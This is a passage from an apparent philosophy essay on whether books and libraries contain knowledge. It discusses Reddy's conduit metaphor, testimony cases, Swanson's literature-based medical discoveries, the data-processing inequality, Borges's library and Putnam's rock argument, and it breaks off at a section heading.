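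The commenter replied that in principle there need be no objective difference between the two books, because a bizarre enough coincidence could make them identical objects. In practice, people from the writer's culture who read the books will almost certainly learn more about the battle from the accurate one.

Two different coincidences could make the books identical. In one, the careless author happens to invent exactly the words that the careful author wrote after years in the archives. Readers of either book will then form the same true beliefs. But readers of the invented book are right only by luck, so they don't know what happened, just as the granddaughter wouldn't know the depth of the well if the farmer had guessed it.

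In the other coincidence, the same marks mean different things to different communities. British readers take "3/4/1815" to be the third of April, while American readers take it to be the fourth of March. A dispatch with that date could be accurate in one country and wrong in the other.

Both cases show that examining the ink alone can't always reveal which book contains knowledge. The commenter's argument therefore works against the claim that knowledge is in the ink, but it doesn't make the knowledge in a book a matter of opinion. It is a fact that one author went to the archives and the other didn't, and someone could check this in library records. It is also a fact that the British write the day before the month.

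### Reddy's toolmakers

Reddy (1979), in *The conduit metaphor*, blamed the English language for how literally people take phrases like "knowledge in a book", which may be only shorthand. He collected remarks about communication, many of them from teachers' comments on students' essays, and found that most treated ideas as objects and words as containers for them. In these expressions, writers put thoughts into words, pack too much into a sentence or produce empty phrases, and readers get something out of an article or find nothing in it. Reddy counted about 140 expressions of this sort and only 30 to 40 that avoided the metaphor. People easily use even a neutral verb such as "communicate" in this way, as when they say that someone communicates her feelings *in* simple words.

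As an alternative, Reddy imagined a compound shaped like a wheel. One person lives in each sector, and the sectors have different plants, rocks and water. Machinery at the hub can pass sheets of paper from one sector to another, but nobody can visit a neighbour or send a sample of anything. The inhabitants know of one another only through the drawings they exchange.

Alex lives among trees and invents a wooden rake for clearing leaves. He sends the others a drawing that doesn't specify wood for the head, since it hasn't occurred to him that anyone might lack it. Bob, whose sector is rocky, makes the head out of stone. The tool is so heavy that he decides it must be for digging up rocks, so he makes it lighter by giving it two big prongs and sends round a drawing of the resulting pickaxe. Alex, who has hardly any rocks, sees little use for it. Curt, who has a swamp to clear, makes a hoe for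 cutting roots, and Don makes a hook for landing fish. People like Alex and Bob need many more drawings before they can work out what each other's surroundings must be like and build the same tool.

The drawings stand for words, and the materials in each sector stand for a person's own thoughts, feelings and perceptions, which nobody can send to anyone else. A reader has to follow the writer's marks to build something from her own materials. If the container metaphor were accurate, the hub would hold a duplicating machine, and when Alex put in his rake, exact copies would appear in the other sectors.

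The two arrangements also go wrong in different ways. A duplicating machine might deliver a broken rake, but anyone could see that it was broken. As Reddy put it, "A damaged rake does not become a hoe." But Bob's pickaxe is a good tool, so he can't tell from it that he has misunderstood Alex.

In *Cultural Appropriation and Frame Conflict*, the blogger tablesaw retells what happens next. An evil magician casts a spell on the inhabitants, who still build tools from drawings but instantly forget doing so and believe the tools arrived ready-made. Fluent readers are in a similar position. Someone who reads "The well in the lower field is 31 metres deep" doesn't notice herself working out which field the sentence is about, so the depth seems to her to be on the page.

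Reddy's story shows that a reader has to contribute something to what she understands, but it doesn't show that she contributes most of it. Bob built a pickaxe and not a canoe because he was following Alex's drawing. The story also relies on the inhabitants answering one another. The granddaughter can't send the farmer a drawing of what she took him to mean, but she can check her reading by lowering a rope into the well. Readers of books about the physical world can often check their reconstructions against it, whereas the toolmakers could do so only by guessing what a tool was for.

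### Whether there are ideas in libraries

Reddy concluded that if words don't contain ideas, then "There are no ideas whatsoever in any libraries." McCarty (2006), in *20.092 problematic metaphors*, quotes the passage for a mailing list of humanities scholars. Reddy's example is the sentence "You'll find better ideas than that in the library." Ideas seem to be in libraries because people think of them as being in words, and the words are on pages, the pages are in books and the books are in libraries. On Reddy's view, the libraries contain only patterns of marks. A person who is good at following these marks, and who has enough thoughts and feelings of her own to draw on, may assemble something that resembles the thoughts of people who died long ago.

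So a library preserves only an opportunity to rebuild a culture, and it is useless without people trained to use it. Reddy complained that governments pay to store more and more signals while letting the humanities decline, as if reading were trivial extraction. His warning is reasonable, and it fits what would happen in Popper's world if the libraries survived but nobody could learn from them.

The claim that there are no ideas in libraries is harder to assess, because "idea" is ambiguous in the same way as "knowledge". Reddy noticed a similar ambiguity in "poem". The word can refer to a text, as in a poem that has forty words, or, on his account, to something a reader assembles in her head, as in a poem that is depressing. There can be as many poems in the second sense as there are readers. If ideas are states of mind, it is true but unsurprising that libraries have none. If an idea is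 a content that many people can think, Reddy's story doesn't rule out ideas in libraries. By the end of the story, Alex and Bob have worked out how to make the same tool, and it isn't odd to say that the successful drawings gave the design.

On the reader-relative view, the knowledge in a library is the opportunity it offers to a trained reader. Reddy is therefore denying that a library literally contains knowledge, but people can still say that it does as shorthand.

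Despite its name, Reddy's conduit metaphor is closer to the objective-content view than to the conduit view. In the metaphor, ideas are inside words and can stay there for years until somebody takes them out. In the conduit view, only the writer and the reader have knowledge. Lachance (2006), in *20.104 problematic metaphors*, made a similar point when he replied to McCarty's message that a conduit is not a container. Someone who holds the conduit view can therefore agree with Reddy that the page has no ideas in it.

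Reddy's claim that readers only build rough replicas is harder for him to answer, because the conduit view requires the granddaughter to end up knowing what the farmer knew. But people can know the same fact while thinking of it differently. The farmer may have pictured the well when he thought of its depth, and she may think only of a number, but they would both buy the same length of rope.

### Meaning that comes from the receivers

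Reddy's toolmakers example still begins with someone who designs a tool and draws it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have defended a receiver-centred account, on which signs can get their meaning from how receivers take them up, whatever the signs' origin.

A made-up case shows how this could happen. A flood leaves a line of pale stones across a bog. People crossing the bog find that the ground beside the stones is firm and start to follow them. After some years, parents tell their children to keep to the stones, and when one sinks, somebody replaces it. By then the stones surely mean that the way is safe, and anyone who moved them as a prank would be misleading people. The flood left the stones there without any intent to communicate, so their meaning came from the people who followed them.

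On this approach, the farm book still has meaning after the farmer dies. Nobody is reading the entry, but people elsewhere still use the same words and numerals, and their use can determine what the entry means. So if derived meaning depends on current use, as Dennett and Haugeland's vending machine example suggests, nobody has to be using that particular page.

A receiver-centred account needs a way to allow for misreading. If the whole household takes "the lower field" to be a field by the river, when everyone else in the valley uses the name for a field by the road, the household is mistaken and the entry's meaning doesn't change. The account can allow for this mistake if meaning depends on a community's practice over time, but not if each reader's response settles what the marks mean to her.

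The stones could also mean that the way is safe without containing the knowledge that it is. The walkers could have followed them only because they looked pretty, and come to say that the way was safe without ever testing the ground. The stones would then have the same meaning, but a stranger couldn't learn from them that the way was safe. What she can learn depends on whether the stones are there because the ground is firm, which has been partly true since the first repairs.

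### Three readers of a tide table

The reader-relative view is easiest to test on a text that people use for several purposes. Suppose a harbour master publishes a tide table for 1887. For one morning in March, it lists high water of 4.8 metres at 6:00 and low water of 1.2 metres at 12:00.

A sailor wants to leave the harbour one morning. She has to cross a sandbank, and she knows from her chart that 0.4 metres of water covers it when the height of the tide is zero. Her boat needs 1.9 metres to float and she wants another 0.6 metres for safety, so the height of the tide must be at least 1.9 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.1 metres.

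The table doesn't give the height between high and low water, but sailors have a rule of thumb for it. Over six hours, the tide falls by one twelfth of its range in the first hour, then by two, three, three, two and one twelfths. Here the range is 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6 metres, and a twelfth of that is 0.3 metres. The rule gives these heights:

| Time | 6:00 | 7:00 | 8:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
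|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of tide (metres) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

So the sailor learns that she has to cross by 10:00. A man whose dinghy needs only 0.5 metres, and who allows the same margin, learns from the same two entries that he can cross at any time, because the water over the sandbank will be 1.6 metres deep even at low tide.

More than a century later, a historian of the port reads the table. She also has a merchant's diary, which records that a schooner came in at 10:30 on the same morning. She knows from the shipping records that the schooner was fully loaded and needed 3.4 metres of water. At 10:30 the tide was about 1.8 metres, so the sandbank had only about 2.2 metres of water over it. She concludes that the merchant got the time wrong.

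A boy who has never learned to read picks up the table too. He can see columns of small marks and may come to recognise some of their shapes, but he learns nothing about the tides. If someone teaches him numerals and explains the columns, he will be able to learn from the table when the water is high. On the reader-relative view, the table will then contain knowledge for him that it didn't contain before, even though the table itself hasn't changed.

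*Knowing and Reading* limits both writer's knowledge and reader's knowledge to what the author meant to communicate, so neither covers what the sailor and the historian learned. The harbour master meant to communicate the times and heights of high and low water. He had never heard of the sailor's boat, and he can't have meant to correct a diary.

The chapter allows that readers learn other things, and its use of Dretske helps explain how. Dretske pointed out that a doorbell's ring carries the information that someone is at the door, that the button is down and that electricity is flowing through the circuit. The host and an electrician can learn different things from the same ring. In the same way, the chapter says, one text carries information about itself, its author and the world. Most of what the sailor and the historian learned also depended on what they already knew. Dretske included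 the receiver's background knowledge in his definition because of this kind of dependence.

### Sugar in a dry cupboard

The knowledge in the tide table could come and go with the boy's lessons and still be a property of the text, so the example doesn't establish the commenter's conclusion that it isn't one. Sugar dissolves in water and not in cooking oil, so its solubility is relative to a solvent, but it is still a property of the sugar. A lump in a dry cupboard is soluble in water even if it never gets wet, and chemists can explain why by examining the sugar. "Soluble" is incomplete until someone names a solvent, and after that there is a fact about whether the lump is soluble in it.

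"Contains knowledge" could work the same way. A sailor who knows her boat and her chart could learn from the tide table when to leave. The table had this property while it was still in the printer's shop, and wouldn't have had it if the printer had left out the heights. The boy's lessons don't change this property. They only make him one of the people who could learn from the table. So the shorthand analysis may be right about what the phrase means but wrong to conclude that there is nothing in the text to look for.

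The comparison with sugar is imperfect, because what a reader can learn from a text depends partly on the text's history and the conventions around it. Two lumps of sugar with exactly the same structure dissolve equally well in water, wherever they came from, but two books with exactly the same ink can differ in what a reader could come to *know* from them, as the books about the battle showed. A text is more like a banknote in this respect. A perfect forgery has the same paper and ink as a genuine note, but it isn't genuine because it didn't come from the bank. Being genuine is a property of the note, even though nobody could discover it by looking at the note alone.

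A defender of the objective-content view may object that the granddaughter can learn the depth from the page because the page contains it, and that the shorthand analysis reverses this explanation. He is right that something has to explain why she can learn the depth from this page and not from a blank one. The marks, the conventions of English and the farmer's measurement together explain it, just as the structures of sugar and water explain why sugar dissolves in water. He can call that combination "knowledge in the content sense", but it includes the conventions and the measurement, which aren't on the page.

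### Which readers count

People who call something soluble without naming a solvent nearly always mean water, but "knowledge in a book" has no such obvious default reader. The commenter spoke of implied agents, who might be the book's actual readers, its typical readers or any possible readers.

Counting only *actual* readers makes the view too narrow. The farm book would contain no knowledge until the granddaughter opened it, and would never have contained any if she had stayed away. The view would then hardly differ from the conduit view. The comparison with sugar would also lose its main appeal, which is that sugar is soluble whether or not anyone puts it in water. People say things like "The answer was in the files all along, but nobody looked" without contradicting themselves.

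Counting *typical* readers fits the books about the battle well, since the commenter was thinking of ordinary literate people from the writer's culture. But we have to specify which group the readers are typical of. If it is the people nearby, a Hebrew book loses most of its knowledge when its owner moves from Jerusalem to a village where one person in fifty reads Hebrew. If it is the general public, an advanced physics paper contains almost none. A better choice is the text's intended audience. Even this leaves out the historian, whom the harbour master never had in mind. It also gives an awkward result for a diary that a man wrote in a private cipher for himself alone, because his family may be quite sure that it contains his secrets.

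Counting every *possible* reader goes too far in the other direction. Popper required only that someone could, in principle, understand a book, which includes the diary and the unread logarithm tables. But suppose a banker has told his daughter that the combination of his safe is made up of the heights in the tide table for her birthday. She can learn the combination from the table, though telling anyone else that the table contains it would be misleading. With enough ingenuity, one could invent a reader like her for almost any fact and almost any page. Other possible readers might have a decoder that supplied nearly all of the content.

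Solubility raises the same problem with possible solvents. Gold dissolves in a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid, yet few people would call gold soluble. If "soluble" meant "soluble in something", the word would apply to nearly everything and be useless.

Even the best possible reader can't get every kind of knowledge from a text. *Knowing and Reading* distinguishes knowledge of facts from knowledge by acquaintance, such as knowing what a Burgundy tastes like. Someone who has read every book about Burgundy still has to drink some to find out. Similarly, the tide table can't acquaint a reader with the feeling of scraping over a sandbank, however much knowledge she brings to it.

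The obvious remedy is to name the readers, as chemists name the solvent when it isn't water. The diary contains secrets for anyone who has the key, and the tide table contains the combination for the banker's daughter. Stated this way, the claims no longer conflict, and some disputes about whether a text "really" contains knowledge turn out to be about which readers the speakers had in mind. The drawback is that we can no longer say how much knowledge a book contains without specifying a reader. This limitation seems acceptable for the tide table, since no single list could cover what the sailor, the man in the dinghy and the historian each learned from it.

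## Can a text hold knowledge that nobody had?

The historian of the port learned from the tide table that a merchant had written down the wrong time, which the harbour master never knew. A conduit theorist can explain this by the other documents she had read. The theorist would have more trouble if a reader could learn exactly what a text states even though its writer didn't know it. The conduit view's fourth premise was that the writer's knowledge and the reader's skill together explain whatever the reader learns. The natural reading is that some writer knew the fact first.

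### Teachers who do not believe their lessons

Philosophers have examined this assumption in work on *testimony*, which covers what people learn by believing what others tell them. Many hold that a listener can learn a fact this way only if the speaker knows it. Michael Dummett insisted that at least the first person in a chain of speakers must have known it. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, collect the cases philosophers have devised against this principle.

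The best-known example comes from Jennifer Lackey. A Catholic school requires its teachers to cover evolutionary theory and keep their own beliefs to themselves. Mrs Smith is a devout creationist, but she studies reliable sources, writes accurate notes and teaches from them. Her pupils seem to come away knowing some evolutionary theory. She doesn't know it herself, because she doesn't believe it. Zimmerman (2008), reviewing Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, sums up her conclusion that people can learn from a reliable speaker whether or not she is a reliable believer.

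The usual reply is that biologists knew the theory before Mrs Smith taught it, so the children's knowledge still came from people who had it, even though she didn't. This reply suits a conduit theorist, because Mrs Smith passed the theory from the biologists to the children much as the cousin who copied the farm book without understanding it passed its contents from the farmer to later readers.

Peter Graham makes this reply too, but his paper *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?* defends a case of his own that avoids it. Mr Jones, another creationist, has learned to understand fossils well so that he can teach evolution. On a field trip he finds a fossil, correctly works out what it shows, and tells the children that a now-extinct creature lived there millions of years ago. He would not easily have told them this if it were false. But he doesn't believe it, because he doesn't believe the Earth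 is a million years old. So the children, if anyone, are the first to know about this creature.

Tyler Burge answers that different people in the chain each had part of the knowledge. Palaeontologists know what such fossils show, and Mr Jones applied what they know to the fossil in front of him. This seems to explain correctly how the children could learn the fact, but on this account nobody knew it before they did. The conduit theorist can keep the fourth premise only by letting "what the writer knew" include knowledge divided among different people, and by allowing for reasoning whose conclusion the reasoner rejected.

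In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel give a stronger case than that of Mr Jones, who is not a scientist. In their version, world-class researchers make a discovery that their religion commits them to denying. They publish the discovery but privately suspend judgement about it. Their colleagues could then learn the result from a paper whose writers didn't know it. Stephen Wright replies that in such cases the writers had good enough reasons to believe the result, even though they didn't believe it, and that readers inherit those reasons. On this amended principle, the first speaker in a chain must have good enough reasons to believe what is said, but nobody in the chain has to believe it.

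One of Lackey's cases is a problem even for the amended principle. A surgeon has altered Bertha's brain so that when she sees a deer, she nearly always takes it for a horse, then lies and says she saw a deer. Her mistakes and lies about other wild animals cancel out in the same way. If Bertha kept a wildlife diary, it would be accurate, even though she would believe almost none of it and have no good reason to. The surgeon knows how her errors cancel out, but he doesn't know which animals she has seen. Lackey thinks people can learn from Bertha what she saw, because her reports are reliable.

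Some critics say that learning from Bertha doesn't give readers testimonial knowledge, because that phrase means knowledge that someone else had first. This objection only affects what we call the reader's knowledge. More relevantly, Elizabeth Fricker and Paul Faulkner argue that anyone who relies on a speaker believes that the speaker knows, and that nobody gains knowledge through a false belief. But people sometimes seem to gain knowledge that way. For example, a host who counts 53 guests when there are 52 still knows that 100 chairs will be enough.

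A writer's knowledge is also not always enough for a reader to learn something. In another of Lackey's examples, Jill has seen an orca and says so, but she wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have said so even if she hadn't. She knows there was an orca, but it is doubtful that her listener can learn this from her. The important factor in all these cases seems to be whether the words depend on the facts in the right way. Graham (2000) concludes in *Conveying Information* that communication conveys information and does not transfer knowledge.

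Sometimes the listener supplies part of what is missing. In Graham's example, Susan tells Bill that Judy knocked over a statue in their library. Susan doesn't know it was Judy, because she is unaware that Judy has a twin, Trudy, who was nearby and could easily have done it. Bill does know once Susan tells him, because he was looking at Trudy when he heard the crash. Two sets of books can likewise each contain something the other lacks, and a reader may need to do little more than compare them.

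### Fish oil and cold fingers

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, searched medical journals for what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Suppose one group of articles shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Someone who read both groups might conclude that A affects C. But if neither group cites the other, and no later article cites them together, perhaps nobody has read both while asking whether A affects C.

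His first example, published in 1986, concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes go into spasm in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, Swanson found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red blood cells unusually stiff. He then searched for articles about those properties of blood that did not mention Raynaud's in their titles, and found some reporting that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Fish oil also reduced platelet clumping, another problem researchers had connected with Raynaud's. He inferred that fish oil might help patients.

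*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compares 25 articles central to the argument about fish oil with 34 on how similar changes in the blood might relieve Raynaud's. No citations or other bibliographic clues marked the connection between the two groups.

In a later letter, Swanson reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had run a controlled trial with 32 Raynaud patients. They concluded in 1988 that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". This is encouraging, but the trial was small and the researchers' conclusion was tentative.

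### Eleven links between magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson published a second example, with eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One was that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity in the cortex that may play a part in migraine. Another was that researchers had associated epilepsy with migraine and had used magnesium-deficient rats to study epilepsy.

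According to *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996), more than 12 research groups had by then reported either that migraine patients lacked magnesium or that they responded well to supplements. These are different findings, since patients can lack magnesium without the lack causing their headaches. Still, the prediction had done well. The paper lists five more examples, including a possible link between sleep and a family of enzymes.

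Magnesium is a less clear example than fish oil of knowledge that nobody had, because a few writers had already linked it directly to migraine. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes a 1967 book on magnesium whose author claimed, in six sentences, to have stopped migraine attacks with injections. In 1973 a doctor named Vosgerau reported the same success with ten patients, but other researchers cited his article only twice in the next 15 years. Swanson discussed these reports in 1988, along with two from 1985. Over the following decade, Vosgerau's article and the two from 1985 received about 57 citations between them, and all but two of the citing papers also cited Swanson. So Swanson revived a neglected claim about treatment and added eleven reasons why it might be true.

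A search of journals also cannot rule out that somebody thought of a connection but never published it. Swanson and Smalheiser admit this, and claim only that they found no trace of the connection in print.

### Whether Swanson found the conclusion or made it

Swanson and Smalheiser say they are looking for objective knowledge in Popper's sense, which can include territory that nobody has subjectively known. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, likewise writes of knowledge that is implicit in the literature although nobody knows it. The librarian Wilson (1977), in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, made a similar claim about discoveries in old records that no living person has read. But somebody once knew those discoveries and wrote them down, as with the depth of the well in the farm book, whereas no article stated that fish oil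 might help with Raynaud's.

The logarithm tables that nobody reads are a closer comparison, but they also state their figures on the page. A route map is a better one because it fixes the distance from the third town to the ninth without stating it. Even though nobody may have added up the stretches between them, it is natural to say that the distance was on the map. If so, one could say that the answer about fish oil was in the journals.

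This has some support, because another team reached the same conclusion from the same articles, although they knew what they were looking for. In *Toward discovery support systems*, Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated the Raynaud's discovery and developed computer methods to help make others like it.

Those who think Swanson made the conclusion can point to the number of other connections he might have drawn. Swanson later counted 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances in a medical index, which makes over 300 million pairs. Many of these pairs have something in common. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked the candidates for Raynaud's by how many intermediate topics they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th for migraine. A measure based on mutual information put them even lower, at 1,512th and 458th.

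Other methods do much better. The most successful versions of the method in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* ranked magnesium first for migraine, using only records from before 1988. They learned which kinds of connection tend to be useful and filtered topics by type. This suggests that the literature pointed to magnesium more strongly than simple counting reveals. But the people who designed the method knew which answer would count as a success, so the result doesn't show that a reader in 1987 could have picked out magnesium so easily. Swanson and Smalheiser say that recognising a meaningful connection takes a high level of expertise, and their software only lists the words that two sets of titles share and leaves the judgement to the user.

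The more serious difficulty is that the articles don't logically imply the conclusion. Fish oil could make blood less viscous, but by too little to warm anyone's fingers, or it could have another effect that cancels out the benefit. Swanson and Smalheiser say they are trying only to point out a connection that may be worth investigating, not to prove it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) agrees that the literature can contain knowledge that no single paper states, but adds that most paths between concepts are scientifically meaningless and that it takes experiments to find out which conclusions are correct.

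Swanson and Smalheiser also looked at indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug that earlier studies had suggested might protect people against Alzheimer's disease. They found an unnoticed indirect connection suggesting that it might make patients' cognitive problems worse. The drug could conceivably do both, in different people or at different stages. The articles contained evidence for each effect, but they cannot have contained both the knowledge that the drug was good for a given patient overall and the knowledge that it was bad for her overall.

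Evidence that nobody has put together can still be strong. Among the forms of hidden knowledge that Davies lists is the combined weight of many weak, independent tests. Say five teams each test a hypothesis that is as likely as not, and each gets a result that is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true. Any one result raises its probability only to 2/3. Together they multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise the probability to 32/33, about 97%. If each team has read only its own result, nobody is in a position to be confident, though a reader of all five articles would be. (The reader also has to know that nobody left unfavourable results in a drawer.)

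*Forgotten and undiscovered knowledge* (Bawden, 2004) describes knowledge as lying undiscovered in the literature, and also describes linking it to other knowledge "to create something new". Both descriptions can be true of fish oil, though they sound incompatible. The evidence was in the journals before Swanson read them, and the hypothesis was new when he thought of it. But the hypothesis was probably not knowledge before the trial.

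### What a writer's state can carry

There is a theorem that seems at first to support the conduit view. Let W be some fact about the world, S the state of the writer and T the text. S includes everything about her that could affect what she writes, such as her memories, habits and nerves. If W affects T only through S, then

I(W; T) ≤ I(W; S),

where I stands for mutual information. In words, the text can't carry more information about the world than the writer's state did. This is the *data-processing inequality*.

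The proof is short. We can split the information that S and T together carry about W in two ways:

I(W; S) + I(W; T | S) = I(W; T) + I(W; S | T).

The second term on the left is the information about the world that the text would add for someone who already knew the writer's state. It is zero because the world affects the text only through her. So I(W; T) = I(W; S) − I(W; S | T), and since mutual information is never negative, I(W; T) can't exceed I(W; S).

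For example, suppose a well is as likely to be dry as not, and the farmer judges correctly nine times out of ten. His state carries 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits about the well. If he also writes the opposite of what he means one time in ten, his entry is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and carries only 1 − H(0.18) = 0.32 bits.

But the inequality limits a text to the information in the writer's *state*, which can include far more than she knows. A clerk who notes when the river freezes each winter may leave a record showing that the ice is coming later, even if he never compares the years. Handwriting that gets smaller can be a sign of Parkinson's disease, so a diary may carry information about an illness its writer hasn't noticed. Pushkin need not have known about the pattern of vowels that Markov found in his verse. Bertha's diary is another example, because her state varies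 with the animals she sees even though her beliefs about them are wrong.

The condition that the world affects the text only through the writer can also fail. If a flood reaches the farmer's shelf after his death, the water line on the book carries information about the flood that he never had. This is information about the world in the ordinary sense, though the book doesn't state it.

With two writers, a text can even be uninformative about a fact that it helps to fix. Ana in Lisbon and Ben in Oslo each toss a fair coin and write down the result. They never communicate. There are four equally likely cases:

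| Ana's notebook | Ben's notebook | Do the coins match? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Yes |
| Heads | Tails | No |
| Tails | Heads | No |
| Tails | Tails | Yes |

Someone who reads only that Ana got heads is left with the first two rows, and the coins match in one of them. So she still has a full bit of uncertainty about whether they match, just as she had before. Ben's notebook alone is no more help. Both notebooks together remove all the uncertainty. If M is whether the coins match, A is Ana's notebook and B is Ben's, then

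I(M; A) = 0, I(M; B) = 0 and I(M; A, B) = 1.

This doesn't violate the inequality, because the two writers' states together also carried one bit about the match. Nobody, including the writers, knows whether the coins matched until someone compares the notebooks. If both entries are correct, the answer follows with certainty, unlike the conclusion about fish oil.

A conduit theorist can say that Ana knew her result, Ben knew his, and the reader had the skill to compare them. That is a fair explanation, and it saves the fourth premise if "the writer" can mean several people. But it gives up the idea that a fact passes from one mind to another through the page. Nobody knew that the coins matched until the reader worked it out, and she needed both notebooks to do so.

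The example also shows why we should be careful about saying that a library contains everything that follows from its books. If a thousand people each toss a coin and record the result in a notebook, they produce 1,000 bits of information. But there are 499,500 pairs of notebooks, and for each pair there is a fact about whether the two coins match. The number of these facts grows much faster than the amount of information, as Swanson and Smalheiser also point out about connections between articles. A defender of the objective-content view can say that the library contains all 499,500 answers, but that doesn't mean it contains 499,500 separate pieces of knowledge, since all the answers follow from the same thousand tosses.

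The inequality also applies to readers. Thinking about the articles could not give Swanson a conclusion that carried more information about fish oil than the articles and his background knowledge already did. The Albany trial did add information, because its results depended on what happened to patients' fingers. But mutual information doesn't measure the work of drawing a conclusion, so the inequality doesn't prove that the knowledge was already in the journals. Flint's video recorder raised the same problem.

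### Borges's library

Some texts have no writer at all. In his story "The Library of Babel", Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains every possible book of a certain format. Each book has 410 pages, each page has 40 lines and each line has about 80 characters. The alphabet has 25 symbols, including the comma, the full stop and the space. A book therefore has

410 × 40 × 80 = 1,312,000 characters,

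and since each of them can be any of the 25 symbols, there are 25^1,312,000 books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish. But if we pretend that the 25 symbols are enough to spell English, one of them describes every well in the farmer's valley correctly.

To pick out one book from *N* equally likely books takes log₂ *N* bits. Here that is

1,312,000 × log₂ 25 = 1,312,000 × 4.644 ≈ 6.1 million bits.

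A single book can hold the same amount, because it has 1,312,000 characters of 4.644 bits each. Directions to a particular book are therefore as long as the book itself. A cleverer catalogue could give some books short shelf marks, but there are too few short marks for most books. Fewer than one book in a million could have a mark at least 21 bits shorter than the full length.

A librarian who wanted the correct book about the wells would therefore have to know its contents before she could find it. If she measured the wells and used their depths to choose the book, she would in effect have written it. The library as a whole gives no information about the wells, because for every book with a well's correct depth there are others with the wrong depth, and all of them would be on the shelves whatever the true depth was.

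Naming one pair of substance and disease out of 300 million takes about 28 bits if nothing narrows the choice. The articles in Swanson's journals supplied much of this. Even the method that ranked fish oil only 1,025th for Raynaud's would have left someone who already had that disease in mind needing about ten more bits to pick out fish oil. In Borges's library, by contrast, the person choosing a book supplies all 6.1 million bits.

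The same reasoning applies to a single sentence that appears by chance. Suppose a machine picks symbols at random from the 25 and happens to print "the well in the lower field is thirty one metres deep". This has 53 characters, so its chance of appearing in any 53 picks is 25⁻⁵³, or about 1 in 10⁷⁴. That chance depends only on the sentence's length, not on anything about the well. The sentence with "thirty two" in it is therefore just as likely, and the one with "thirteen", which is two characters shorter, is 625 times as likely to appear in its own 51 picks.

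The printed sentence is true. If the practice of English readers can give meaning to marks that nobody wrote, the sentence probably also means what it seems to mean. But like a lucky guess by the farmer, it carries no information about the depth of the well, so the granddaughter can't come to know the depth from it. Popper's criterion still seems to count the sentence as objective knowledge. This is a good reason to prefer the more cautious version of the objective-content view, which requires a reliable source.

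Truths that a reader can check by thinking are an exception. If the machine can print digits and it prints that 54,173,879 is 7,919 times 6,841, she can multiply the two numbers and know that this is correct. Finding those factors herself, by dividing by each prime number in turn, would have taken nearly 900 divisions. A valid proof that appeared by chance could teach her a theorem in the same way, even if nobody had ever proved it before. Her skill explains how she knows that the proof is valid, but neither her skill nor any writer's knowledge explains how she came to have it. So the fourth premise is false in this case, however loosely we read "the writer". Yet the machine could just as easily have printed the wrong factors, and until she did the multiplication, nothing distinguished the right ones as knowledge.

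## How much of the content does the reader supply?

In Borges's library, whoever picks out the correct book about the wells has to supply its contents. Someone with only one page can supply its contents in much the same way, by choosing a decoder to suit it. Suppose a machine types the letters QXJBM at random, and someone writes a program that prints "The well in the lower field is 31 metres deep" for any input. That program decodes QXJBM as the depth of the well. Other programs could decode it as a recipe for soup or as a depth of 13 metres.

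Nobody would accept that QXJBM contains the depth of the well. But the farm page also needs a decoder, the granddaughter's English, and it isn't obvious why her English should count when the program that decodes QXJBM doesn't. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the same difficulty about computation when they argued against the theory that the mind works like a computer.

### A rock and a wall

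Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, carries out the computation of every finite-state machine that has no input. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven minutes, a rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. We can call the conditions it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. If *a* means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and *b* means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", then the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, exactly as the machine goes through A and B. The same method works for any other finite-state machine without input, because anyone can group the rock's conditions however they like.

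Searle claims in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an old word-processing program, because some pattern of moving molecules in it has the same structure as the program. He thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably rule this out. His deeper point is that something is a 0 or a 1 only because somebody treats it as one, so being a symbol is not a physical feature like mass.

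Chalmers replies that the rock matches only what the machine did on one occasion, whereas a machine must also be one that *would* have done the right thing in other circumstances. If a typist had pressed a different key, WordStar would have put a different letter on the screen, and nothing in Searle's pattern of molecules ensures this. Chalmers admits that one can patch Putnam's argument, because a rock that contains a reliable clock, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, has enough dependable states to match every machine that takes no input. He concludes that such machines are too simple to model a mind. Few objects match a machine that takes input and has many parts that can vary independently.

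Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited time, any such object goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on a single run, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. This is a problem for using Chalmers's reply to defend books, because a page doesn't do anything and so has no other behaviour to get right. It is more like the record of a single run than like a machine.

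The nearest equivalent test for a page is to ask what the decoder would have done with a different string. The program that prints the sentence about the well fails, because it prints the same sentence every time. A slightly more complex decoder passes. It shifts the five letters it receives back through the alphabet by 20, 23, 16, 23 and 21 places, wrapping from A to Z. This turns QXJBM into WATER, and any other string into something else. But its author chose those five numbers to get WATER, so this decoder also stores the message, in a less obvious form. With 24, 4, 21, 14 and 8, the same letters become STONE.

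### Counting the decoder

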